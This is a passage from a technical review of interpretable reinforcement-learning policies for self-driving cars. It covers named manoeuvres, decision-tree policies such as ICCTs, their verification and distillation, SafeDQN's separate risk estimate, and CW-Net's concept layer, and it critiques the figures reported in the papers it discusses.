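|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (PPO) | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.086 | 0.01 |
| Named manoeuvre, conventional controller | 10.4 | 6.2 | 0.022 | 0.33 |
| Named manoeuvre, learned control | 11.0 | 7.6 | 0.039 | 0.09 |
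| Lane and target point, learned control, safety mechanism | 12.6 | 8.0 | 0.013 | 0.03 |

The new method drove fastest and steered most gently. Direct control had the fewest collisions, but Jin and colleagues consider it overcautious because it mostly followed slower traffic. They don't say what the collision rate is a percentage of. It cannot be the share of drives with a collision, because the test had 100 drives and a single collision would be 1%. The collision rates are therefore useful only for comparing the policies with each other.

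An easier way to simplify the policy's choice is to remove some of the control commands. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, started with 11 steering values and two throttle values in CARLA. One of their policies used action masking, which temporarily blocks some actions, so that it could choose only steering values within two places of the current one. Another chose a change in steering of at most 0.2 in either direction, instead of a steering value.

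The policy that chose changes in steering reached a fixed level of reward after 1.0 million training steps, compared with 1.9 million for the policy with the full set of actions and 2.8 million for the masked policy. The best design depended on the route. On straight test routes, the masked policy and the one that chose changes completed every drive, while the policy with the full set completed half. On routes with one turn, the policy with the full set completed 75% of drives, the one that chose changes 70% and the masked policy 25%.

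Delavari and colleagues give interpretability as one reason for reducing the choice of actions, but they did not measure it. A shorter list of actions makes the output readable only if the actions mean something to a person, and "steer 0.1 further left" is no easier to interpret than a steering value.

### What the name of a manoeuvre reveals

De Cooman and Suykens argue that their policies are easier to interpret because anyone can see which option is active. This is largely true for lane changes. A safety driver who sees "change lane left" knows, without a map or drawing, what the car will do over the next five seconds, unless the option ends early.

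In De Cooman and Suykens's own results, an action's name can be misleading. For sideways movement, "emergency" and "maintain" normally both hold the car's position. The trained policies came to slightly prefer "emergency", so a display would sometimes have shown an emergency during ordinary driving. De Cooman and Suykens suggest a small penalty in the reward to prevent this. Their best design, the hybrid policy, also gives only a number for speed instead of a named option, which is as ambiguous as PlanRL's acceleration.

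A manoeuvre's name is even less reliable when a second network does the steering. Jin and colleagues reward the lower network for safety, speed and smoothness but not for reaching the upper network's target point, so it can steer the car away from the chosen lane. They don't report how often the car reached the target point.

Skills learned from recordings may not have names. A network might represent one as a list of numbers that produces half a lane change with light braking. An engineer can replay the skill and call it "drifting left", but the same numbers may produce something different at another speed. Parameters with a physical meaning, such as the car's final position and speed, avoid this problem.

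None of these outputs explains why the policy chose the manoeuvre. The master policy in De Cooman and Suykens's design is a neural network that estimates the value of each available option, and the car takes the option with the highest value. An engineer can read these values but can't see how the network produced them, as is also true of a network that scores trajectories.

The hand-written conditions around the network are more informative. "The car did not move right because the gap was too small" and "the car abandoned the lane change because its speed fell below 3 m/s" can both be faithful explanations, since the program applies these rules explicitly and anyone can repeat the calculation. Options of this type therefore give readable reasons why the car could not do something and why a manoeuvre ended, but not why it chose one of the remaining manoeuvres over another.

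### Unusual situations and late reactions

In an emergency, the right manoeuvre may be a strange one that is not on the list, though De Cooman and Suykens count it as an advantage that the car will never perform such a manoeuvre. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry and the best response is to brake and swerve one metre to the left. De Cooman and Suykens's lane-change option aims for the centre of the next lane and takes five seconds. If it follows the same type of smooth curve as PlanRL's planner, the car will have moved only about 20 centimetres sideways after the first second. The policies that Delavari and colleagues trained have a different limitation, which is that they cannot brake and their only throttle settings are 0 and 0.2.

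Continuous parameters can make manoeuvres more flexible. De Cooman and Suykens propose a lane change with an adjustable duration, and an adjustable sideways distance would allow the one-metre swerve. But the more parameters a manoeuvre has, the less a person can learn from its name. "Move left by one metre in 1.2 seconds" is a short description of a trajectory, which people would probably find easier to read as a line on a map.

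Committing to an option causes a different problem, because a master policy that has to wait for the option to end cannot respond to anything new until then. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres during a five-second lane change. De Cooman and Suykens's options end early when the braking criterion fails, which covers the most dangerous cases. They do not end early when a better choice appears, such as staying in lane because the lorry is leaving at the next exit.

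The usual remedy is to let the master policy interrupt an option. At every step, the program switches if choosing again has a higher value than continuing the current option. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never lowers the expected return, provided the values are correct. In one of their examples, a program crosses a plane by heading for one landmark after another. It takes 600 steps if it must reach each landmark before turning and 474 if it may turn early. The best possible route, without options, takes 425.

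Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that how the policy was trained also matters. In a small grid world, a policy trained to commit to its choices needed 12 steps on average when it committed and 11 when it could choose again at every step. A policy trained to choose at every step needed 8, but 14 when it had to commit. Adding interruption to an already trained policy therefore gives only part of the benefit, and removing it from a policy trained with it may make the driving worse.

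In practice a network estimates the values, and its estimates contain errors. When De Cooman and Suykens tried interruption in some smaller experiments, the car frequently abandoned its lane changes. They recommend penalising the policy for each interruption, so that it switches only for a substantial gain.

Penalising the policy for switching manoeuvres would reduce motion sickness and also make the manoeuvre names more informative, since a name is useful only if the car usually completes the manoeuvre. If the policy can switch every tenth of a second without penalty, "change lane left" predicts little more than the next steering value does. Forbidding switches altogether would make the name a reliable forecast, but the car would react late. Developers could measure where a policy falls between these extremes by reporting how often the car completes the manoeuvres it announces and how quickly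 it abandons one when the traffic changes.

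## Decision trees and other policies that can be read in full

Trajectories and manoeuvres make a policy's output easier to read, but a neural network still chooses them. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduces interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs). These small decision trees output steering and acceleration values, as Roach does, but a person can follow the calculation from input to output.

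ICCTs are difficult to reconcile with the argument against raw control commands. Suppose a tree tests only whether the car ahead is more than 30 metres away. If it is, the acceleration is 0.1 times the difference between the speed limit and the car's speed. If not, the acceleration is −0.5 times the closing speed. A car that is 25 metres behind a lorry and closing at 4 m/s gets an output of −2 m/s². On its own, that number is as uninformative as any of Roach's outputs, but anyone who has the tree can say why the car braked and what would have changed the decision. Roach's decisions lack this explanation because a neural network produces them, rather than because its outputs are commands.

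An ICCT has a readable decision rule but not a readable output, the reverse of PlanRL. The tree computes commands for one time step, not a plan, so a person still needs a rollout to see where the car will be in three seconds. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that a steering angle may mean little to end users without further processing.

### Training a tree with hard tests

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments. Moving a threshold in a decision tree from 30 to 30.1 metres rarely changes any decision, so training provides no information about which way to move it. This is one reason *SPOT* (2025) describes optimising tree policies as notoriously difficult.

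Differentiable decision trees get round the problem with soft tests. Each node computes a probability *y* of answering yes:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of input features, *w* is the list of their weights, *b* is the bias, and α sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes. The output mixes all the leaves in proportion to their probabilities. Every feature can affect every test, so a soft tree is about as hard to read as a small network.

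Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, then hardened it by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each node and making each node's decision a strict yes or no. The hardened tree is a different policy from the one that training optimised. On a lane-keeping task, a soft tree scored 465 and its hardened version scored −43,526.

ICCTs harden every node throughout training. In an example from Paleja and colleagues, a node takes two features with values 2 and 3. Its weights are 2 and 1, its bias is 1 and α is 1.

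1. The program keeps the feature with the largest weight, ignoring signs. This is the first feature, so the node now depends on 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.
2. The formula above turns 3 into a probability of 0.95.
3. The program rounds this to a definite yes.

Since 2*x*₁ − 1 is positive exactly when *x*₁ is more than 0.5, the node now tests whether the first feature is above 0.5, and the second feature no longer affects the result.

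Rounding removes the slope that training needs, so the program uses a trick called the straight-through gradient. It computes each answer *h* as

$$h = h_{\text{hard}} + h_{\text{soft}} - \text{const}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

The last two terms cancel, so the tree acts on the hard answer. But when the program calculates how to adjust the weights, it treats the last term as a constant and so uses the slope of the soft answer. The adjustments are therefore only approximately right, but the tree that drives during training is the same one that people will read afterwards.

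Each leaf contains a short formula instead of a fixed output:

$$a = \sum_{k \in K} \beta_k x_k + c$$

Each leaf of the tree gives the action as a weighted sum of a few features plus a constant. The designers limit how many features a leaf may use, and training determines which ones. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves and two features per leaf, a person can work out the action by checking four conditions, multiplying two features by their weights, and adding the results to the constant.

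One path in a published decision tree for landing a simulated spacecraft applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. It sets the main engine's thrust to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. Anyone can apply this rule, but it is much less obvious why 2.1 is a good number.

### Results against neural networks

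Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on six tasks. Two of these, balancing a pole and landing the spacecraft, do not involve driving. In the third, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. In the other three, the goal is for one car to smooth the flow of simulated human traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring, or a figure of eight with an intersection in the middle. The policies receive exact positions and speeds from the simulator.

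The comparison included neural networks of three sizes and a tree distilled from the largest. The table gives average rewards over five random seeds for the four driving tasks.

| Policy | Parameters | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, two features per leaf | 125–205 | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
| ICCT, all features in each leaf | 253–2,189 | 476.6 | 120.7 | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
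| Distilled tree | 46–122 | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Small network | 103–221 | 474.7 | 121.8 | 646.4 | 868.4 |
| Medium network | 407–3,266 | 467.9 | 121.8 | 1,239.5 | 1,077.7 |
| Large network | 69,377–83,458 | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

According to the abstract, ICCTs match or outperform the alternatives "by up to 33%" with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is the tree's lead over the average of the three networks on the multi-lane ring. Its lead over the best of them is about 3%. The parameter figure compares the tree with the largest network, but the best network on that ring is the medium one, which has about 16 times as many parameters as the tree.

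Trees did worse on some tasks. In lane keeping, the tree with two features per leaf scored below all three networks, including one of almost the same size. Letting each leaf use all 12 features closed most of the gap but made the formulas much longer. The same trade-off was clearer in the spacecraft task, where a tree with eight leaves scored 190 with one feature per leaf, 258 with two and 301 with all eight features. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing. On the figure of eight, the large network and the distilled tree both did slightly better than any ICCT.

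These results are good evidence that a readable rule can compete with a neural network on small tasks. They are weaker evidence about safe driving, because three of the four driving tasks are about smooth traffic.

The team also ran an ICCT on one of 14 small robots driving round a figure of eight in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. A screen highlighted the tests and the leaf in use at each moment. The demonstration shows that the policy works on physical machines at low risk. It also shows a limit of readability. The tests concern the positions and speeds of numbered vehicles, so a viewer might see that a decision depended on the speed of vehicle 9 without knowing why that vehicle matters.

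### Motorway driving and a test with readers

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an extended paper, adds two tasks modelled on real American motorways. In one, the car joins a stretch of the I-94 in Michigan from one ramp and leaves by another. The policy receives 19 numbers: the car's speed, lane and progress, plus the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each of four lanes.

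The best tree had four leaves and 49 parameters. In ten test drives it had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes, and it earned slightly more reward than any network. A network with 862 parameters was equally safe, while the largest, with 71,426, had one collision, two hard brakes and three unsafe lane changes. (The simulator prevents real collisions by braking sharply, so any deceleration above 10 m/s² counted as one.)

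However, the other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. Picking the best of five trees after only ten drives each makes the method look more dependable than it may be. An engineer could in principle read the tree that made 30 unsafe changes and find the leaf responsible, which would have been a good test of how useful readability is. On the other motorway, the I-280 in California, two of six trees earned significantly more reward than the networks.

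Paleja and colleagues then asked 34 people to work out a policy's output by hand from its inputs. Each person did this three times for a tree, for the same type of tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and for a neural network. People were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with the network, and they rated the tree more interpretable. They did about equally well with the tree and the paragraph. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved accuracy.

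This is a direct test of simulatability, which few papers on interpretable driving attempt. But the participants only had to do the arithmetic to work out an acceleration. They did not have to predict the car's manoeuvre or find a fault in the policy, and an assessor would need to do both. The traffic picture did not help them, which is a little worrying because it suggests that people could do the arithmetic without connecting it to the road.

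### What a proof about a tree covers

With a tree, a computer can also easily find exact answers to some questions about the policy. Paleja and colleagues consider what range of outputs the policy can produce for a given range of inputs. Their example is checking that the car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres.

The tests in a tree divide all possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. Suppose one leaf applies when the gap *g* to the car ahead is between 5 and 20 metres and the closing speed *c* is between 2 and 10 m/s. Its formula for acceleration is 0.1*g* − 0.6*c*. A formula of this kind always takes its highest and lowest values at corners of the box:

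- The highest acceleration is 0.1 × 20 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 m/s².
- The lowest is 0.1 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −5.5 m/s².

So the car can speed up towards a slower vehicle 20 metres ahead. An engineer can find this fault and the exact situation in which it is worst with two calculations, and could correct it by changing one number.

The program repeats this for every leaf. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. For neural networks, the corresponding problem is NP-complete at best. Every known exact method can take exponential time in the size of the network, though small networks are often manageable in practice.

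Specialised tools can verify some policies that a person would find hard to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* describes safety checks for policies that combine the outputs of many trees, and a person would struggle to follow all the trees at once.

The proof for ICCTs also covers only one decision at a time. It can establish that the car will brake at 5 m/s² in a certain situation but not that this will prevent a crash, which depends on how the car and everyone else move afterwards. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that whether a tree keeps a system safe over time is undecidable even for systems with the simplest dynamics, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Over a limited period, the question is PSPACE-complete, which is at least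 as hard as NP-complete. The large advantage that trees have over networks when verifying single decisions therefore does not carry over to whole drives.

Computers can still settle particular cases. Schilling and colleagues note that bounded model checking, an established method, works if time advances in steps. A real car moves continuously, so dividing its motion into steps weakens the guarantee.

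A proof about a whole drive also needs assumptions about other road users. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* applies model checking to a conventional behaviour planner, in work connected with the automotive suppliers Bosch and CARIAD. Its base scenario has three straight lanes, and the result depends on the rules that the surrounding cars are assumed to follow. Such a proof does not cover a driver who breaks those rules or a motorcycle that the sensors miss.

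### Copying a trained network into a tree

Distillation is an older way to obtain a tree, in which developers train a neural network and then fit a tree to its decisions. The simplest version fits the tree to a recording of the network's driving, and it fails for the same reason as simple imitation learning. In lane keeping, a 256-leaf tree made this way scored −359. The distilled tree in the table above scored 395 with only 16 leaves because it learned through DAgger, as Roach's students do. In DAgger, the student drives while the expert supplies the right actions.

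*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which produces decision trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's. The paper also proved that VIPER's tree for a toy version of Pong never loses. The same proof was impossible for the original Atari game because its equations of motion were unavailable.

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied distillation to motorway driving in *Can you trust your autonomous car?*. They first used reinforcement learning to train a network to drive safely, with the help of required safety distances. They then extracted a decision tree from the network in a way meant to preserve or improve safety. They report that the tree was safer than the network, and they prove that the policy avoids all catastrophic events.

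The proof holds for linearised dynamics, which replace the true equations of motion with straight-line approximations. These are accurate near the conditions they were made for and less accurate elsewhere, such as in a hard swerve. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with this work, later listed it among methods that "rely on simplifications to provide safety guarantees". The proof is a valuable check on the policy's logic, but it cannot show that a real car would avoid every crash.

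Paleja and colleagues object that a distilled tree is only an approximation of the network. This is more serious if the network drives the car and the tree merely explains it, because Rudin's criticism then applies and the explanation will sometimes be wrong. If the tree drives, its mistakes in copying the network may make the driving worse, but anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy that controls the car. The distilled tree had the highest score of all in the figure-of-eight result, so copying need not make the driving much worse.

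A more persistent problem is that trees can be too large to read. *SOS* (2019) describes a strategy for safely following another car that began as a list of almost 6 million configurations. Converting it to a tree reduced it to about 2,713 nodes, and accepting a larger distance between the cars reduced it to 1,247. A computer can check a tree of that size, but few people would read it, and the task was only to follow one car.

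Researchers are still looking for smaller trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from distilled trees and uses their size as a measure of interpretability. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, searches for small trees directly, so it doesn't need a good network to copy. A small tree is usually easier to read, but the traffic-ring trees show that readability also depends on what the tests mean to a person.

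### Separating risk from usefulness

In their 2022 paper, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues also object that a steering or throttle value means little on its own, but they take a different approach. Their method, SafeDQN, chooses among named actions: change lane left or right, adopt one of several target speeds, or continue as before.

An ordinary policy of this type estimates one value for each action. If the value of a lane change is low, nobody can tell whether the policy considers it dangerous or merely slow. SafeDQN trains two networks. One estimates the usefulness *Q* of action *a* in state *s*, and the other estimates its risk *Q*<sub>C</sub>, which is the expected cost of future collisions. The car takes the action with the highest combined value:

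$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)$$

(The paper prints a plus sign here, but its costs are positive and the policy is meant to avoid them, so a minus must be intended.) The weight λ starts at 100. Training raises it when collisions exceed a set limit and lowers it when they fall below that limit.

Suppose λ is 100, and changing lane has a usefulness of 60 and a risk of 0.2, while staying has a usefulness of 50 and a risk of 0.01. Changing lane scores 60 − 20 = 40 and staying scores 50 − 1 = 49, so the car stays. "The car stayed because the lane change was too risky" is a faithful account of this comparison. But neural networks produced all four estimates, so the account doesn't explain why the risk of changing lane was estimated at 0.2.

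The table compares SafeDQN with PPO in six simulated scenarios. The crash rates come from 100 test drives per policy, averaged over four training runs.

| Scenario | PPO crashes (%) | SafeDQN crashes (%) | PPO return | SafeDQN return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 8 | 0 | 141 | 150 |
| Right turn | 10 | 0 | 111 | 156 |
| Roundabout | 18 | 0 | 118 | 44 |
| Motorway driving | 20 | 18 | 144 | 107 |
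| Motorway merging | 2 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Motorway fork | 6 | 0 | 148 | 132 |

SafeDQN was clearly better on the two turns. The zero crash rates for the roundabout and merging are less impressive, because a car can avoid crashing by standing still. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points, and the average returns were 44 and 5, so the car evidently failed to reach it on many drives. For both PPO and SafeDQN, the team also considered only policies with crash rates in the lowest tenth of each training run.

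A separate risk estimate has the advantage that engineers can test it. In the first three scenarios, the risk network flagged 93 to 96% of the actions that led immediately to a crash, and nearly all its warnings were correct. In ordinary motorway driving, it flagged 86% of such actions, but only about a fifth of its warnings preceded a crash. These figures come from driving collected during training, so they may overstate the network's accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that the vehicles influencing the estimates were mostly sensible ones, such as nearby cars about to cross the self-driving car's path, but that small changes in the input could alter the estimates considerably.

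SafeDQN is therefore easier to examine than a single network, but it isn't a readable decision rule. It gives a person two opaque numbers instead of one, though each has a definite meaning that can be tested.

### Camera images and city traffic

All these trees depend on a short list of meaningful inputs. The best motorway tree needed 19 numbers, while Roach's bird's-eye image contains more than half a million. A camera image is even less suitable, since its only features are pixels. A large enough ICCT has been proved able to approximate any continuous function, but the proof is little help because it sets no limit on how large the tree must be.

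One reply is that the tree should take the output of a perception system as its input. The VIPER paper considers it reasonable to require meaningful inputs in safety-critical systems, because most proofs of safety need a model of the world in those terms. A separate perception system can supply them. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that handle both images and text to supply the features, so that nobody has to design them by hand. In both arrangements, a network identifies pedestrians. If it misses one, the car can hit that person, and the tree's explanation, "no pedestrian within 20 metres", will be false even though it accurately reports why the tree chose that action.

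A fixed list of inputs also works poorly in a city. On a motorway, the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane cover most of what matters. A junction may have three cyclists, a bus and a child on the pavement, and the most important one changes from moment to moment. Readable policies can handle this if they are programs rather than trees. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, simulates several candidate paths and scores them. It came close to CarPlanner in the tests by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, and *LAP* (2025) names its family of planners as winner of the nuPlan challenge. So a policy that engineers can read in full may lose very little performance when a simulator supplies exact positions. However, the program is longer than a small tree and does not use reinforcement learning.

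Recent systems that drive from camera images make only part of the policy readable. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to compute how the car would move from its current motion into each candidate trajectory. If the car is turning left, for example, the program computes the sway that a sudden move to the right would cause. A neural network estimates collision risk and compliance with road rules. CodeWAM scored 93.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, compared with 91.7 for the best rival listed. But the program assesses only smoothness, so an assessor can't read in code how the system judges whether a path is safe, which is the part they would most want to see.

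*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) uses a readable logic program to derive high-level decisions from explicit rules, and the rest of an end-to-end system turns them into a trajectory. To make the system faster, its developers are considering distilling the whole chain of logic into a small neural network, but this would discard the readable part. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) already trains a network on the recorded steps of a rule-based planner. The record is faithful to the planner's reasoning, but the network's driving may not follow the same reasoning.

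### Trees that show a plan

Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, address the weakness that ICCTs share with Roach. They point out that people think in plans lasting many steps, while an ICCT outputs one action at a time, so their trees output the next several actions together.

They tried two ways of using these plans. In the first, the car's action is a weighted average of what the latest plan and earlier plans proposed for that moment. With three-step plans and a weight that halves with age, the newest plan contributes 57%, the previous one 29% and the oldest 14%. The later steps of each plan therefore affect the driving, but they may become noise if older plans get very little weight. In the second, the car follows only the first action of each plan and shows the rest to the user, and training rewards the tree for accurately predicting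 its own later actions.

Longer outputs need more parameters, so the program also adds and removes branches during training, which made trees up to 50% smaller. The most successful trees started as distilled copies of a network that already planned several steps ahead. These trees matched neural networks in three of four simulated tasks with up to 80% fewer parameters.

Of these methods, this comes closest to combining a readable rule with a readable output. But turning a list of future steering values into a line on a map still requires a model of the car's motion. In the second design, the displayed actions also don't control the car, so the plan is only a forecast, and the next decision may differ from it.

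## Concepts and written reasons attached to a decision

A decision tree needs a short list of meaningful inputs, which is hard to supply in a crowded city. Other researchers keep a large neural network and have it produce a readable explanation with each decision. Some pass the decision through a concept layer, whose units stand for named situations such as "close to cyclist". Others train the model to write a reason in words before it plans a trajectory. In both cases, it is hard to find out whether the reason given produced the decision.

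### CW-Net's concept layer

In September 2026, Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature*. It modifies an existing planner trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded human driving by adjusting scores until the trajectories people chose tend to score highest. The trained planner scores a set of candidate trajectories and picks the best.

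A large network first turns the scene *s* and a candidate trajectory τ into a list of internal features *z*, which have no names. In simplified notation, the original planner's final layer *f* then turns these features into a score:

$$R_{\text{original}}(s,\tau) = f\big(z(s,\tau)\big)$$

CW-Net replaces that layer with a concept layer *c* and a new reward layer *g*:

$$R_{\text{CW}}(s,\tau) = g\big(c(z(s,\tau))\big)$$

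The new score depends only on the concept values, so two candidates with identical values get identical scores. The concepts therefore have to describe the candidate as well as the scene. For example, "Approaching stopped vehicle" should be true of a path that continues towards a parked lorry but not of one that stops well short.

An engineer could use this to test whether a concept affected a decision. In an invented example, the reward layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −10 and "making progress" by 4, then adds the results. Driving on has concept values of 0.9 and 1, so it scores −5. Stopping has values of 0.1 and 0, so it scores −1, and the car stops. If the engineer sets the stopped-vehicle value to zero for both candidates, driving on scores 4 and stopping scores 0. The car would then drive on, which shows that the concept caused it to stop. The decoded picture that Chen,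 Li and Tomizuka produced would fail this test, because it came from a side branch that had no effect on the driving.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors.

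### A phantom vehicle and a cyclist

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver behind the wheel, using an experimental planner with known gaps. The road tests covered parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist.

In the test with the cone, the car repeatedly stopped near it, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

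The car also stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's display suggested that it was not, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis confirmed that a backup safety system had stopped the car. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision.

The two accounts of this test differ slightly. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on that detection. Both could be true if a part of the car other than the model detected the cyclist. In either case, the car's good behaviour gave the driver the wrong idea about the planner, and the concepts helped to correct that idea.

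The team also ran larger online studies with non-expert users, based on driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. This improvement is better evidence than a rise in trust, because even explanations with no information can raise trust. But it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because a display that merely correlated with the car's behaviour would also help people predict it.

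The display may be less useful at speed, because drivers needed time to interpret its probabilities and a safety driver has little time in an emergency. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner.

### When a concept has the wrong name

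Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful and writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". In the cyclist test, however, the backup system braked without a concept triggering it, so the claim can apply only to the planner's choice of trajectory.

For that choice, the formula supports part of the claim well. The concept values determine the score, as long as the CW-Net version of the planner is driving. If the original planner drove and CW-Net only supplied the display, CW-Net would be an imitation of the planner, and Rudin's criticism of such explanations would apply.

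The formula does not show that a unit's name is correct. A unit is called "approaching stopped vehicle" because the researchers trained it on scenes with that label, but it can still be active when no vehicle is there. The Rundown AI reports that the paper's validation results contain errors in concept classification. Two measures of such errors are precision, the share of a unit's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the unit detects.

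A unit's name can be correct even if its precision is low. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle, and a unit detects nine of them but also activates in 5% of the other scenes. It produces about 50 false detections, so its precision is only 15%. But a stopped vehicle is about 15 times as likely when the unit is active as in an average scene, so the unit does detect stopped vehicles, though poorly.

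Whether the false detections have something in common matters more. If they are scattered among unrelated scenes, "the planner stopped because it wrongly detected a stopped vehicle" is a reasonable explanation. If most of them occur beside long shadows, the unit may be a shadow detector that also responds to lorries, and the explanation would be right about the unit but wrong about what activated it. An engineer could test this by adding and removing shadows while keeping everything else the same. Removing the cone was a useful experiment of this kind, but it only ruled out the cone and did not establish what had activated the stopped-vehicle unit.

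Poor recall makes an inactive concept hard to interpret. When "close to cyclist" is inactive, the planner might not be using information about the cyclist, or that information might be reaching the score through another concept. In the cyclist test, the later analysis of the braking showed which explanation was correct.

### Information leakage

Even an accurate concept can carry information that its name does not cover. Suppose "close to cyclist" has a value of 0.80 on a dry road and 0.83 on a wet one. A person would read both as "probably close to a cyclist", but the reward layer can use the difference to make the car brake earlier on the wet road. The display would not show that the wet road affected the braking.

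Researchers call this leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it as a concept layer passing on information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms:

- task leakage, where a concept's value carries extra information about the final answer
- inter-concept leakage, where a concept's value carries extra information about another concept
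- leakage through a side channel, where the final layer receives information that bypasses the concepts altogether.

Task leakage has a compact definition:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here *C*<sub>i</sub> is the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*<sub>i</sub> is the network's value for it, and *Y* is the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The network's value for a concept should not give more information about the answer than its true value does.

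Another measure of leakage, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts alone. If the best achievable accuracy is 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six percentage points must come from information beyond the true concepts.

Leakage can also be tested in practice. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes retraining a model with shuffled concept labels, so that a picture of a cyclist might carry the labels of an empty road. Because these labels contain no information about the picture, a model that still gives good answers must be using its concept layer to pass on other information. A second test replaces the model's own concept values with the correct ones. This should help a model that relies only on the concepts, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model depended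 on hidden information. In these tests, one older design leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

A low leakage score can be misleading, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four designs. A standard concept model scored 0.052, two others scored 0.098 and 0.108, and ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts carry almost no hidden information and can't explain the answer. Developers therefore have to show both that the decision depends on the concepts and that the concepts contain only what their names suggest.

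The simplest way to limit leakage is to round every concept to yes or no, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This removes the difference between 0.80 and 0.83. In a planner like CW-Net, however, rounding would also remove distinctions the planner needs. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so many candidate trajectories would share one and tie for first place. "Close to cyclist" would have the same value at half a metre as at a metre and a half. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes another remedy, which is to restrict the model to a predefined structure of reasoning that blocks connections that make no sense.

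CW-Net's performance gives some reason to suspect leakage. Using only named concepts, it drives almost as well as the original planner, which could use all its unnamed features. Either the concepts cover nearly everything that matters for choosing a trajectory, or their exact values carry more information than their names suggest. Training a copy with shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations, but neither MIT News nor Tomov reports such a test. Without one, the claim that the concepts determined the planner's choice is much better supported than the claim that their names explain it.

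### Models that write a reason before planning

A sentence can describe almost anything, including things the designers of a concept list did not think of. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in camera images and text and can produce both text and driving actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a VLA that writes a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its causes. For example, it might write that the car should stop because a pedestrian is on the crossing.

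A separate network, the action expert, then produces a trajectory of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. Internally, the trajectory is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, so it resembles a list of future control commands that a program converts into a path. A decision takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

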